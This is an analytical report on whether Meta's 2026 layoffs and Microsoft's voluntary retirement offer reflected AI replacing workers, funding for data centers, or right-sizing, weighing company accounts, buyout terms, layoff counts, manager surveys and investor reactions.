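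Meta funded its increased capital spending by ending share buybacks and borrowing, and the money saved on 8,000 salaries was small by comparison. It spent $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026, which was enough to cover the $20.2 billion rise in capital spending between those periods. Meta also borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter.

But cutting payroll raises operating profit, while borrowing and ending buybacks do not, so it is a reasonable response to depreciation even for a company that can easily raise cash. This version of the spending trade-off fits Meta's accounts best. They show pressure on profit margins, which would get worse as Meta put more of its new data centers into use. They don't show the shortage of cash that Zuckerberg suggested when he told employees that compute and people were competing for the same capital.

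Share-based compensation also squeezed the margins. In the second quarter, it rose by $2.82 billion from a year earlier, more than depreciation did. That three-month increase was almost as much as the layoffs would save in a year. The Miami Herald put the largest packages for AI researchers at $100 million. If such a package covers four years, it costs $25 million a year, as much as 64 employees on the median pay. The savings from the 8,000 layoffs would pay for about 124 researchers on those terms.

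This complicates the claim that Meta moved money from people to machines. It moved some, but it also spent more on fewer people. Both kinds of spending were for AI, so the evidence still favors a spending trade-off over plain right-sizing. If Meta had only been trimming a bloated payroll, its pay costs should have fallen.

The accounts don't show whether Meta also expected AI to do the work of those who left, because a cut made for that reason saves as much as one made to pay for chips. But the modest savings are a reason to doubt that money was the only motive. Meta accepted a staff revolt and the loss of experienced engineers for savings equal to about 4% of its operating profit, which is easier to understand if its executives also thought a smaller company would work better.

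### What Meta did with the savings

Riemer and Peter had suggested judging the layoffs by whether the companies only kept the savings or went on to hire people with different skills.

Meta did not keep the savings as profit. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter costs of $51.6 billion, 68% more than a year earlier. The total includes a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with US states over teenagers' mental health. Without that charge, costs still rose by 36%, faster than revenue, and the operating margin fell from 40% to 35%. Excluding legal charges and severance, Meta spent about $3.3 billion more in the third quarter than in the second, although many of the 8,000 laid-off employees had left the payroll by then.

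More of the money went into computing than into new employees. Capital spending in the quarter was nearly double that of a year earlier. Analysts' average forecast for 2026 had risen by more than $14 billion since April, to about $140 billion, according to a note by Melissa Otto of S&P Global that Gerut cited. Riemer and Peter's test doesn't cover this outcome, in which a company neither keeps the savings nor spends most of them on people.

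The evidence on hiring is thinner. Meta's headcount fell by 2,500 in the second quarter even with the 8,000 laid-off employees still counted, so it was replacing only some of the people who left. It filled many of its new AI jobs by transferring existing employees instead of recruiting. In June, Zuckerberg admitted that Meta had "made mistakes" in the overhaul (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'*). None of this suggests that Meta had worked out which skills it lacked and recruited people who had them.

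Meta seems to be preparing to recruit or acquire more talent. In October, it announced a new class of non-voting shares for January 2027 to support investment, acquisitions and employee compensation, according to Xinhua. The shares would let Meta pay employees without using cash or reducing Zuckerberg's control. The plan doesn't specify which employees would receive them, but Meta would have less need for the shares if it expected to keep shrinking.

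Hiring AI specialists after the layoffs would be poor evidence about why the 8,000 lost their jobs, because Meta was already competing for AI researchers and would probably have hired more of them whatever its reason for the layoffs. Whether Meta refills the old jobs would be better evidence. If it again hires recruiters, salespeople and ordinary product engineers in large numbers, then AI did not make them unnecessary, and Meta either cut too deeply or needed the savings only temporarily.

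After the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, Meta's headcount grew again, by 10% in the first full year and 6% in the next. Nearly all of the 8,000 laid-off employees should have dropped out of the count by the time Meta reports its figures for the end of 2026, expected in late January. A total well above 67,500 would mean headcount had started to grow again.

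## What Microsoft's buyout terms, headcount and accounts show

Little of the evidence about Meta applies to Microsoft. Zuckerberg explained Meta's layoffs to employees at his town hall, but Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, is not known to have done the same for the April buyout offer, and no internal plan comparable to Project OT has become public. The best evidence is the offer itself, because its terms determined which employees could accept it.

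### Who could take the offer

Microsoft's buyout offer required an employee's age and years of service to add up to at least 70. A 52-year-old with 20 years at the company qualifies with 72, while a 30-year-old hired in 2021 has about 35. Anyone who joined in 2021 would have to be about 65 to qualify, so the offer excluded nearly everyone Microsoft recruited during the pandemic.

The buyout also excluded employees above senior director level and anyone on a sales incentive plan, according to HCAMag's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce*.

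Eligible employees learned the details on May 7 and had 30 days to decide. GeekWire's *Microsoft employees learn details of voluntary retirement package* described an internal summary of the terms:

- a lump sum of eight to 39 weeks' base pay
- up to five years of health coverage, free for the first year
- six more months of vesting for stock awards, or 12 months for people with at least 24 years' service

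Some longer-serving employees could keep all their eligible stock awards on the original schedule.

According to The Seattle Times, employees up to level 64, a senior position, received a lump sum of one week's pay for every six months of service, while directors, at levels 65 to 67, received two weeks' pay. At the lower rate, the 52-year-old with 20 years' service would have earned 40 weeks' pay, which the cap reduced to 39. A director reached the cap after ten years. A 65-year-old who joined in 2021 at a lower level would have received ten weeks' pay. Microsoft could have ended that person's health coverage early because Medicare, the public insurance program, starts at 65.

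"Retirement" was a loose description. GeekWire found no apparent restriction on taking another job, and a 48-year-old who joined Microsoft at 26 would have qualified. GeekWire also reported that some eligible employees in their late 40s did not see this as a benefit.

### Whether the offer could still be right-sizing

Microsoft's buyout offered the most to people who had joined long before the pandemic. That was a strange way to undo pandemic hiring, if that was the aim, since the company could have laid off recent recruits or at least offered them money to leave.

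But a company's payroll can be too large even if it hired the right people. If a senior engineer costs $400,000 a year and a junior one $200,000, one senior departure saves as much as two junior ones. Microsoft could promote someone into the vacant post and cut a more junior job.

Domenique Camacho Moran, an employment lawyer at Farrell Fritz, thought cost was part of the reason for Microsoft's buyout offer. In *More than 90,000 tech workers have been laid off this year* (Munis, 2026), she suggested that Microsoft's employees were doing necessary jobs, "maybe at prices that are too high." If so, the offer would be aimed more at reducing the wage bill than the number of staff. Moran also thought buyouts were becoming more popular because AI and financial pressures had led businesses to decide they needed fewer people. She was interpreting the offer from outside, and Microsoft declined to comment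 to Munis.

A voluntary offer is poorly suited to this purpose because the employer doesn't choose who accepts. Moran said buyouts attract underperformers who fear dismissal, but also people who expect to find another good job. GeekWire reported warnings that Microsoft could lose engineers who had built systems it still depended on. In a layoff, the company can keep those people, though Moran noted that it has to assess each employee's skills and performance to reduce the risk of lawsuits.

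The buyout terms are even harder to reconcile with the idea that AI had already replaced workers. A company whose software had taken over particular jobs would want the people in those jobs to leave. Microsoft selected people by age, length of service and seniority, and apart from the sales exclusion, it is not known to have considered their jobs. This doesn't rule out cuts made because executives expected AI to replace workers later. If they thought it would reduce the need for staff almost everywhere, they might not mind much which teams shrank first.

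### Headcount since 2019

Microsoft counts its employees at the end of its fiscal year, on June 30. The table's figures come from Microsoft's latest annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), and from earlier ones. The last column shows the cash it spent on property and equipment, excluding leased assets.

| Year to June 30 | Employees | Revenue | Operating profit | Property and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
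| 2019 | 144,000 | $125.8 billion | $43.0 billion | $13.9 billion |
| 2020 | 163,000 | $143.0 billion | $53.0 billion | $15.4 billion |
| 2021 | 181,000 | $168.1 billion | $69.9 billion | $20.6 billion |
| 2022 | 221,000 | $198.3 billion | $83.4 billion | $23.9 billion |
| 2023 | 221,000 | $211.9 billion | $88.5 billion | $28.1 billion |
| 2024 | 228,000 | $245.1 billion | $109.4 billion | $44.5 billion |
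| 2025 | 228,000 | $281.7 billion | $128.5 billion | $64.6 billion |
| 2026 | 223,000 | $331.8 billion | $155.2 billion | $116.0 billion |

Microsoft hired quickly during the pandemic, especially in the year to June 2022, when it added 40,000 people, some of them through acquisitions. But its revenue kept pace, growing by 58% between 2019 and 2022 while headcount grew by 53%. Over the same period, Meta's workforce almost doubled while its revenue rose by about 65%. Microsoft then announced 10,000 layoffs in January 2023.

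By June 2026 Microsoft had only 1% more employees than four years earlier, and 67% more revenue. The claim that it still had surplus staff from the pandemic is therefore at least as weak as the same claim about Meta. The revenue comparison somewhat overstates how lean Microsoft's staffing was, because much of the growth came from renting out computing power, which depends more on data centers than on people.

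Microsoft also kept hiring while it laid people off. It cut more than 15,000 jobs in 2025, including about 6,000 in May and 9,000 in July. RTTNews' *Microsoft To Cut 9,000 Jobs* quoted a spokesperson as saying the July cuts would position the company "for success in a dynamic marketplace," an explanation too general to identify a specific cause. Yet headcount fell by only 5,000 between June 2024 and June 2026, so apart from those layoffs, Microsoft must have hired roughly 10,000 more people than it lost.

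They were not all doing the same kinds of work as the people who left. GeekWire's *Microsoft cut product R&D jobs, added operations roles over the past year* (2025) reported the earlier changes, and the latest annual report continues the series:

| Employees at June 30 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 86,000 | 89,000 | 89,000 |
| Product research and development | 81,000 | 80,000 | 77,000 |
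| Sales and marketing | 45,000 | 44,000 | 43,000 |
| General and administrative | 16,000 | 15,000 | 14,000 |
| Total | 228,000 | 228,000 | 223,000 |

Operations, which includes data centers, product support, consulting and manufacturing, was the only group that grew over the two years. Product development lost 4,000 jobs, which GeekWire's *Microsoft product R&D jobs decline for second straight year, new filing shows* presented as a sign of how Microsoft was reshaping its workforce in the AI era. That may be right, but product development also includes many video game developers, and Microsoft canceled major Xbox projects in July 2025. The annual report doesn't separate game developers from the engineers who work on Windows or Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

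### What Microsoft told staff and investors

Coleman's April memo, as quoted by Munis, presented the offer as a kindness to employees who might want to leave "on their own terms, with generous company support." That explains why employees might accept the offer, but not why Microsoft was willing to pay them to leave.

Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, came closer to giving a reason. Before the earnings call on April 29, she told employees in a memo Microsoft would create smaller, more focused teams with clearer responsibilities, according to Business Today's *Microsoft hints at workforce reduction despite 18% revenue hike in Q3 FY26* (2026). On the call, Microsoft (2026) told investors that headcount was already lower than a year earlier. Hood linked this to building "high-performing teams that operate with pace and agility" and expected headcount to fall again in the fiscal year that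 began in July.

Hood's explanation is about how quickly teams work. She did not say that AI would do the work of the people who left, or that Microsoft needed their salaries to pay for data centers. Her explanation resembles Meta's argument for small pods, but leaves out the AI agents that were supposed to make the pods possible. Small (2026), in *For the First Time, Microsoft Is Offering Voluntary Retirement*, wrote that Microsoft claimed smaller teams could accomplish more with AI tools. Hood's remarks about headcount include the claim about smaller teams but not the part about AI tools.

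Hood's forecast for the new fiscal year does suggest a trade-off between staff and AI spending, though. She expected operating expenses to grow by a mid to high single-digit percentage as Microsoft spent more on computing power, data and talent for AI, while the number of employees fell. Within that budget, employing fewer other people would leave managers more to spend on computers and specialists. This was the closest Microsoft came in April to describing such a trade-off, and Hood never said that savings on staff would pay for AI.

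Outsiders were more willing to link the retirement program to data center spending. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, mentioned the program when it wrote on April 30 that Microsoft was looking for ways to cut costs and put the money into data centers. Like Workman's similar claim, this is a reasonable inference from the budget, but it doesn't establish what Microsoft's executives intended.

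### What the figures for AI-written code can show

In April 2025, Nadella said that software had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories for some projects. The remark has since appeared in coverage of the company's job cuts as if it measured how many programmers Microsoft no longer needed. The figure was a year old when Microsoft made the retirement offer, and the share had probably risen.

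But even an exact figure would cover only one part of an engineer's job. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest designing, testing, fixing and discussing it. If AI writes 30% of the code and all of it takes equal effort, the engineer saves 12% of the week, or about five hours of a 40-hour week, but spends some of that time checking what the AI wrote. A team of ten might manage with nine, or it might keep all ten and build more.

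Nadella gave investors a different figure in July, when he said that one in three pull requests, or proposed code changes, on GitHub involved an agent. Developers around the world use GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so the figure mostly describes other companies' programmers. "Involved" could also mean either that an agent wrote the whole change or that it only commented on it.

The expected cost of the retirement program is better evidence of which staff it affected. Hood forecast a one-time cost of about $900 million, including $350 million in cost of revenue, which covers the cost of delivering products, including support staff and data centers. That 39% share is close to the 40% of Microsoft's workforce who work in operations. The comparison is rough because pay differs between jobs and the program covered only the United States, but it suggests that Microsoft expected people to leave from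 across the company, rather than mainly from the engineering teams whose code AI was helping to write.

### How much the program could save

Microsoft has not published an estimate of the savings. The estimate below assumes that about 8,750 people were eligible and that Microsoft leaves the vacated jobs unfilled. Because those eligible were experienced US employees, it also assumes that each costs the company $250,000 to $400,000 a year, including stock and benefits.

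| Share who accept | People | Annual savings |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 2,600 | $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion |
| 50% | about 4,400 | $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion |
| 100% | 8,750 | $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion |

Coleman's July figure of "more than 30%" puts the actual result near the top row. Savings of $0.8 billion, a plausible middle value, would be about half a percent of Microsoft's operating profit. For Meta's layoffs, the share was about 4%.

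The savings also look small beside Microsoft's capital spending. On the April call, Hood forecast roughly $190 billion for calendar 2026, including about $25 billion from higher component prices. The price increases alone would equal more than 30 years of savings. As with Meta, depreciation is a fairer comparison. If servers last six years, $0.8 billion in annual savings offsets a year's depreciation on $4.8 billion of them, which is about what Microsoft spent on chips and other short-lived equipment every two and a half weeks in the quarter to June.

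In July, Microsoft (2026) lowered its capital spending forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion because of an accounting change, without changing its underlying plans. The company had raised its estimate of how long its data centers would last from 15 years to 25, so it would classify more of its future leases as operating leases, which it doesn't count as capital spending.

GeekWire pointed out that the $900 million cost was roughly one day's revenue. Microsoft based that estimate on an undisclosed assumption about how many people would accept. If it expected only 30% to accept, the cost would have been more than $340,000 a person. That seems high for a package with at most nine months' base pay, even with health coverage and stock, so Microsoft may have expected more people to accept. Hood later said the program had cost less than expected, which fits this, but she gave no final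 figure.

### Whether Microsoft needed the money

Microsoft was under much less financial pressure than Meta. In the year to June 2026, its spending on property and equipment rose by $51.4 billion, but its cash from operations rose by $46.8 billion, which covered most of the increase. After paying for property and equipment, it had about $67 billion of the year's operating cash left. It also bought back $16.7 billion of its own shares, more than in the previous year, while Meta had stopped buying back shares.

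The AI buildout did affect Microsoft's profit margins. Out of every $100 of revenue:

| | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $31.20 | $32.10 |
| Operating expenses | $23.20 | $21.20 |
| Operating profit | $45.60 | $46.80 |

Data centers and the growing use of AI products pushed up the cost of revenue. Operating expenses, which include the pay of most engineers, salespeople and administrators, grew by only 7% while revenue grew by 18%, which more than offset the higher cost of revenue. Holding down the payroll therefore helped Microsoft report a higher margin during a huge construction program. The retirement program did not contribute to that increase because it produced only costs that year.

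Pressure on Microsoft's cash was about to increase. At the end of June, the company had contractual obligations of $744 billion, mostly for leases and data center purchases, with $242 billion due within a year. Its operations had brought in $183 billion in cash in the year just ended. Hood told investors in July that Microsoft expected to "remain free cash flow positive," a modest forecast after a year with $67 billion in free cash flow. She also expected the operating margin to fall by less than a percentage point. An executive preparing for such a year might well look for lasting savings, even small ones.

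Microsoft's accounts are therefore consistent with a trade-off between spending on computing power and spending on staff, but they support it less strongly than Meta's do. Microsoft could easily afford to keep the employees it invited to leave. Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that computing power and people were competing for the same money, but no Microsoft executive is known to have told those employees the same.

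### Who left and what followed

Microsoft has not published exactly how many people accepted the buyout, what jobs they held or how many of those jobs it refilled. Its US headcount fell by 4,000 to 121,000 in the year to June 2026, but that change also reflects the July 2025 layoffs and ordinary hiring and resignations. Some people who accepted may still have been on the payroll on June 30.

Coleman's July message suggests that Microsoft filled some vacancies with existing employees. She wrote that the company had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the past year, including 500 that month. Microsoft was also assembling 6,000 engineers and industry experts in a new unit, Frontier Company, to help customers build AI systems. Like Meta, it was moving people toward AI work while reducing its total headcount, although nobody has reported that it drafted engineers into labeling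 data.

About a month after the deadline for accepting the offer, Microsoft eliminated 4,800 roles, nearly twice the number of people who had accepted it. The program may have fallen short of what managers wanted, but the offer and the cuts also affected different groups. Coleman wrote that the July cuts were mostly in Xbox and the commercial business. The commercial business, which sells to companies and governments, probably employed many of the people on sales incentive plans who had been unable to apply for retirement.

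Ordinary right-sizing explains the Xbox cuts well. Xbox revenue fell 7% over the fiscal year, and sales of consoles and other hardware fell 29%. GamesBeat's *Microsoft reports strong Q2 results amid big Xbox layoffs* reported that the division laid off 1,600 people in July and planned to lay off 1,600 more over the next year. It also noted that Microsoft had expanded dramatically in games a few years earlier. But a shrinking games business does little to explain why Microsoft had offered retirement to people throughout the company in April.

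Coleman denied that AI was replacing the people cut in July, but she told employees that it could now automate some of their daily tasks and that other parts of the business would need similar changes. She added that Microsoft would keep exploring programs like the retirement offer. In October, Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 people, almost seven times as many as in April. By then, the "one-time" program looked more like an early step in shrinking the whole company, which Hood had told investors to expect, than a single reduction in senior staff.

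## How far employers' stated reasons for layoffs can be trusted

Almost everyone in this dispute relies on what companies say about themselves. Many skeptics doubt executives who attribute layoffs to AI but believe Zuckerberg's statement that AI tools were not driving Meta's. They may be right in both cases, but executives can have as much reason to distort the truth when they deny that AI caused layoffs as when they claim it did.

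Brady (2026), in *One reason CEOs tie layoffs to AI*, described a motive unrelated to shareholders: attributing layoffs to AI encourages the remaining employees to adopt the technology. Zuckerberg also wanted his employees to use AI, but he had reason to reassure them that they were not losing their jobs to it. The same aim could lead one chief executive to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs and another to play it down.

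An executive's stated reason is more credible if he would have been unlikely to give it were it false, and if other evidence supports it. Zuckerberg's claim that Meta was offsetting the cost of data centers is fairly credible, because his employees didn't want to hear it and Meta's accounts partly support it. His denial that the cuts were connected to the reorganization is much less credible, since it suited him and the documents on Project OT contradict it. No such documents have leaked from most companies, so researchers count stated reasons, survey managers or study share prices instead.

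### How Challenger counts the reasons

The best-known figures on employers' stated reasons for layoffs come from the monthly reports of Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Its researchers use public statements and government filings, according to HR Dive. The firm's *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) for May sorts planned job cuts under 24 headings, including AI. The figures add up to the total, so each job counts under only one heading, even if the employer gave several reasons.

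Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) gives the totals up to November. The table combines these totals with those in Challenger's earlier reports, and some rows show the difference between two cumulative totals.

| 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 27,645 | 217,362 | 13% |
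| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August and September | 7,423 | 96,162 | 8% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| Total | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

AI tools did not get worse between May and October, so their abilities can't explain why the share fell from 40% to 3%. The count is based on announcements, so a few large employers can double or halve a month's figure. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble announced a plan to cut 20% to 30% of the jobs in its product-supply operations by 2030, partly because of AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies that month, and this plan probably accounts for many of them. Because the plan runs to 2030, it is evidence of what managers expect from AI, not of what AI was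 doing in November.

Employers have also changed how they label layoffs. In the first half of 2025, Challenger attributed 20,000 cuts to technology, but only 75 of them explicitly to AI. Andy Challenger suspected that some companies were describing AI-related layoffs as a "technological update." In the first five months of 2026, the firm recorded only 1,353 cuts under that heading and 87,714 under AI. Some of the increase in AI layoffs is therefore relabeling, but most of it isn't, because the two categories together rose from about 20,000 cuts in six months to about 89,000 in five.

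The AI category in Challenger, Gray & Christmas's layoff counts probably also combines different causes. Andy Challenger of the firm said in April that technology companies were often citing "AI spend and innovation." If the firm files such announcements under AI, its total includes people laid off to pay for data centers as well as people replaced by software.

Challenger's published tables are organized by reason and industry, so readers can't look up which reason it gave for Meta's layoffs. The 8,000 layoffs would fit within the 21,490 cuts that Challenger attributed to AI in April or the 12,912 it attributed to cost-cutting, and Gale's memo could justify either classification.

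Challenger probably counted Microsoft's offer to about 8,750 employees under voluntary severance and buyouts, not as an AI layoff. It recorded 9,295 cuts in that category in April, after only 361 in the previous three months combined, and Microsoft's offer is by far the most likely explanation for the jump. If so, Challenger also counted everyone who was eligible, although most of them stayed.

The count is a good record of how often employers blame AI for layoffs, which they have done more often since 2025. But it can't show whether they are telling the truth.

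### The claim that AI caused 47.9% of technology layoffs

In April, many articles reported that AI was responsible for almost half of the technology layoffs so far that year. The figure came from Nikkei Asia, which had taken it from RationalFX, a financial research firm. RationalFX compiled layoffs from official notices, the news site TechCrunch and two online trackers, and then made its own classification of their causes. Not all the employers had given AI as their reason.

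ITEdgeNews (2026) reports that RationalFX counted 78,557 layoffs worldwide and attributed 37,638 of them, or 47.9%, "directly or indirectly" to AI and the automation of workflows. The software company Oracle accounted for 25,254 of those, or about two-thirds. RationalFX called Oracle's cuts "entirely AI-driven" because Oracle was shifting resources into automation and AI infrastructure. That explanation fits cutting jobs to pay for AI at least as well as it fits software doing people's work.

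Without Oracle, the AI share falls to 12,384 of 53,303 layoffs, or 23%. A few weeks earlier, RationalFX had linked a similar share to AI, 9,238 of 45,363 layoffs, or about 20%, according to BusinessGhana's *AI blamed for one in five tech layoffs* (2026). The share then more than doubled, mainly because RationalFX added Oracle and counted all of its cuts as linked to AI.

The AI share also depends on how many jobs Oracle cut. Tom's Hardware reported the 47.9% figure but wrote that Oracle had recently cut "more than 10,000" positions. If the true number were 10,000 and everything else stayed the same, the share would be about 35%.

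RationalFX's claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. TweakTown wrote that the job losses were "directly linked" to AI, dropping RationalFX's "indirectly." Tom's Hardware attributed them to a reduced need for human workers. Yet Alan Cohen, an analyst at RationalFX, had described several trends "being reported under the same headline," including the correction of pandemic hiring. He thought automated systems were in many cases far from ready to replace people.

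RationalFX's data ended around April 1, so the figure also predates the April announcements. It included 2,200 earlier layoffs at Meta but none of the 8,000, and Microsoft was not among the ten companies with the most layoffs.

### What managers say in surveys

Surveys might be a better guide to managers' reasons than statements to investors, because managers have less to gain from misleading a researcher. The most relevant survey took place in December 2025, just before Meta's executives began planning Project OT. Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, who runs the Return on AI Institute, surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries, according to HRTech Cube's *Study*.

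According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the results, which appeared in Harvard Business Review, more than 600 of the executives said they had laid people off in anticipation of what AI would be able to do. Another 29% had slowed hiring for the same reason. Only 2% had made large layoffs because of AI they were already using.

These figures are not directly comparable, because the 2% covers only large cuts, while the 600 executives appear to include those who made small ones. A company that dismissed ten people because software had replaced them would not be in the 2%. The institute also said in its press release that nearly 90% had "reduced or frozen hiring" in anticipation of AI, but that figure seems to combine executives who laid people off with those who only hired less.

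Even so, the survey is good evidence that executives commonly expected AI to replace workers by the time Meta drew up its plans. It doesn't fit either of the simpler explanations, that AI has already taken the jobs or that companies are only pretending it matters. But it can't show whether an executive's expectations were the main reason for a layoff or just one reason that came to mind when a researcher asked about AI.

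The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that 80% of those whose companies had piloted AI or other autonomous technology had also reduced their workforce, whether or not the technology was producing returns. That share may be no higher than normal, since S&P Global (2026) found that 83% of the companies in its index of 1,200 large firms had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. The survey therefore doesn't establish that AI leads to layoffs. But Meta's workforce grew by 6% in 2025, so a general tendency to shrink does little to explain its layoffs.

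Forrester, another research firm, found that 75% of business leaders agreed that AI isn't a replacement for employees, and 80% thought it would mostly add to what employees could do. Yet 58% had slowed hiring until they knew more about how AI would affect their operations. These answers are compatible, although Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next* presents them as a paradox. A manager who doubts that AI can replace anyone may still put off hiring for a job that could change within a year. Meta closed 6,000 vacancies while Li was telling investors that she didn't know how large the company should be.

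Resume.org, a résumé website, came closest to getting managers to admit to AI washing. In its survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, 59% said that when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, they emphasized AI because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints, according to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association. Conffab's *The Great Turnover* (2026) gave more of the results:

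- 9% said AI had fully replaced certain roles
- 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires
- 45% said it had little or no effect on staffing

About 17% named AI or automation as the main reason for layoffs in 2026, the same share as named reorganization.

These answers suggest that many managers exaggerate AI's role, though a manager can emphasize AI without inventing its role. If a company is short of money and also expects AI to help, a manager who mentions only AI leaves out the other reason. Hiring managers don't usually write a large company's layoff announcements, and the 59% covers hiring freezes as well as layoffs. The finding is even harder to apply to Meta and Microsoft because neither company's memo emphasized AI.

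Survey results depend heavily on what the researchers ask. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, 90% of organizations said they were getting value from AI. In a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, about 90% of executives believed AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. Both findings can be true if "value" includes benefits like better forecasts or happier customers. But a writer could use either number to support almost any view of AI layoffs.

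Managers are not very good at predicting their own cuts, either. McKinsey (2026) found that the staff reductions companies attributed to AI over the past year fell well short of what respondents had expected. Meta likewise canceled its November layoffs. These shortfalls don't show that the expectations were insincere, though.

### What New York's layoff notices can add

Large employers in the United States must give advance notice of mass layoffs, and since March 2025 New York has asked them on its notice form whether technological innovation or automation is a reason. But the rules don't require notice for people who leave voluntarily or retire, so Microsoft had no reason to file one for its April offer.

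For Meta, the form would cover only employees in New York. Meta could truthfully answer "no" if it was cutting jobs to pay for data centers, and could defend that answer if it only expected AI agents to do the work later. A "no" would therefore be evidence against AI having already replaced the workers, but little evidence against other ways AI could have led to the cuts. A "yes" would be more informative, because an employer has little to gain from telling a state labor department that it is automating jobs.

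### Whether investors reward AI layoffs

Skeptics often say that executives credit AI for layoffs because investors like it. Block's example seems to support this. Its shares jumped after it announced 4,000 layoffs, which Dorsey said were not the result of financial trouble. But Meta's shares fell 9% after it raised its capital spending forecast on April 29. Investors' reaction to AI seems to depend on whether it lowers a company's payroll or raises its spending.

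If AI is the more flattering explanation for layoffs, Li passed it up when she told investors that a leaner company would help offset Meta's investments. But she had a motive for giving this reason too, because investors who are nervous about the cost of data centers will be glad to hear that Meta is saving money elsewhere.

Two share-price movements are also very weak evidence. Meta published its quarterly results on the same day as the new forecast, so investors were reacting to both. Its April layoffs can't have surprised investors much, because Reuters had reported the plan in March, and the share price probably already reflected some of the expected savings when Gale wrote her memo.

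A study of many announcements is more useful, because the other news affecting each company tends to average out. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. In *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, Ma (2026) reported that the average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero, and that the reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases. He named Block as one of the exceptions.

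A forum thread, *A survey of 1,000 hiring managers*, quotes an article reporting that Goldman Sachs had found by late 2025 that investors were punishing companies for layoffs attributed to AI. This evidence is thirdhand and deserves little weight, but it is consistent with Ma's result.

Investors do not reliably reward companies for AI layoffs. That weakens the usual explanation of why executives would falsely blame AI for layoffs, but doesn't refute it, because executives act on what they expect investors to do. Ma wrote that managers expected both AI investment and job cuts to make their companies more valuable. A chief executive who had just watched Block's shares jump might expect the same, even though Block was unusual.

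Ma's average also doesn't compare similar layoffs for which companies gave different reasons, which is the comparison needed to test whether crediting AI improves investors' reactions. If investors usually respond badly to layoffs but neutrally when the company credits AI, then crediting AI helps, even with an average reaction of zero.

Ma and his colleagues also found that announcements of AI investments and of job cuts attributed to AI increased together, and that some companies began laying people off before they invested, to free up money. The timing fits well with a trade-off between spending on AI and spending on staff. But a company that expected to need fewer people once its new AI system was running might also cut jobs early.

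### What economy-wide studies can show

Both sides also cite the labor market as a whole. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-market research firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026) that the labor data did not show AI replacing workers "en masse." That is good evidence against the claim that AI is already replacing workers across the country, but it is weak evidence about Meta, whose 8,000 layoffs equal about one in every 20,000 US payroll jobs. Meta could have replaced all 8,000 people with software without visibly changing the national figures.

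Studies that do find an effect have the same limitation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That may be an early sign of AI replacing workers, but it does not directly bear on Microsoft's April offer, because almost nobody under 45 could have qualified for it.

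In November, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. They suggested AI as a possible cause, but attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. If Meta contributed to the gap, the 6,000 vacancies it closed fit that explanation better than the 8,000 people it laid off.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Fortune article in December. The total relies on the companies' own explanations, so its size doesn't make those explanations more reliable. Goldman also estimated that construction work tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above its trend. If Meta laid off a recruiter to help pay for a data center and blamed AI, that layoff would count toward the first figure, and the jobs of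 the electricians who wired the building would count toward the second.
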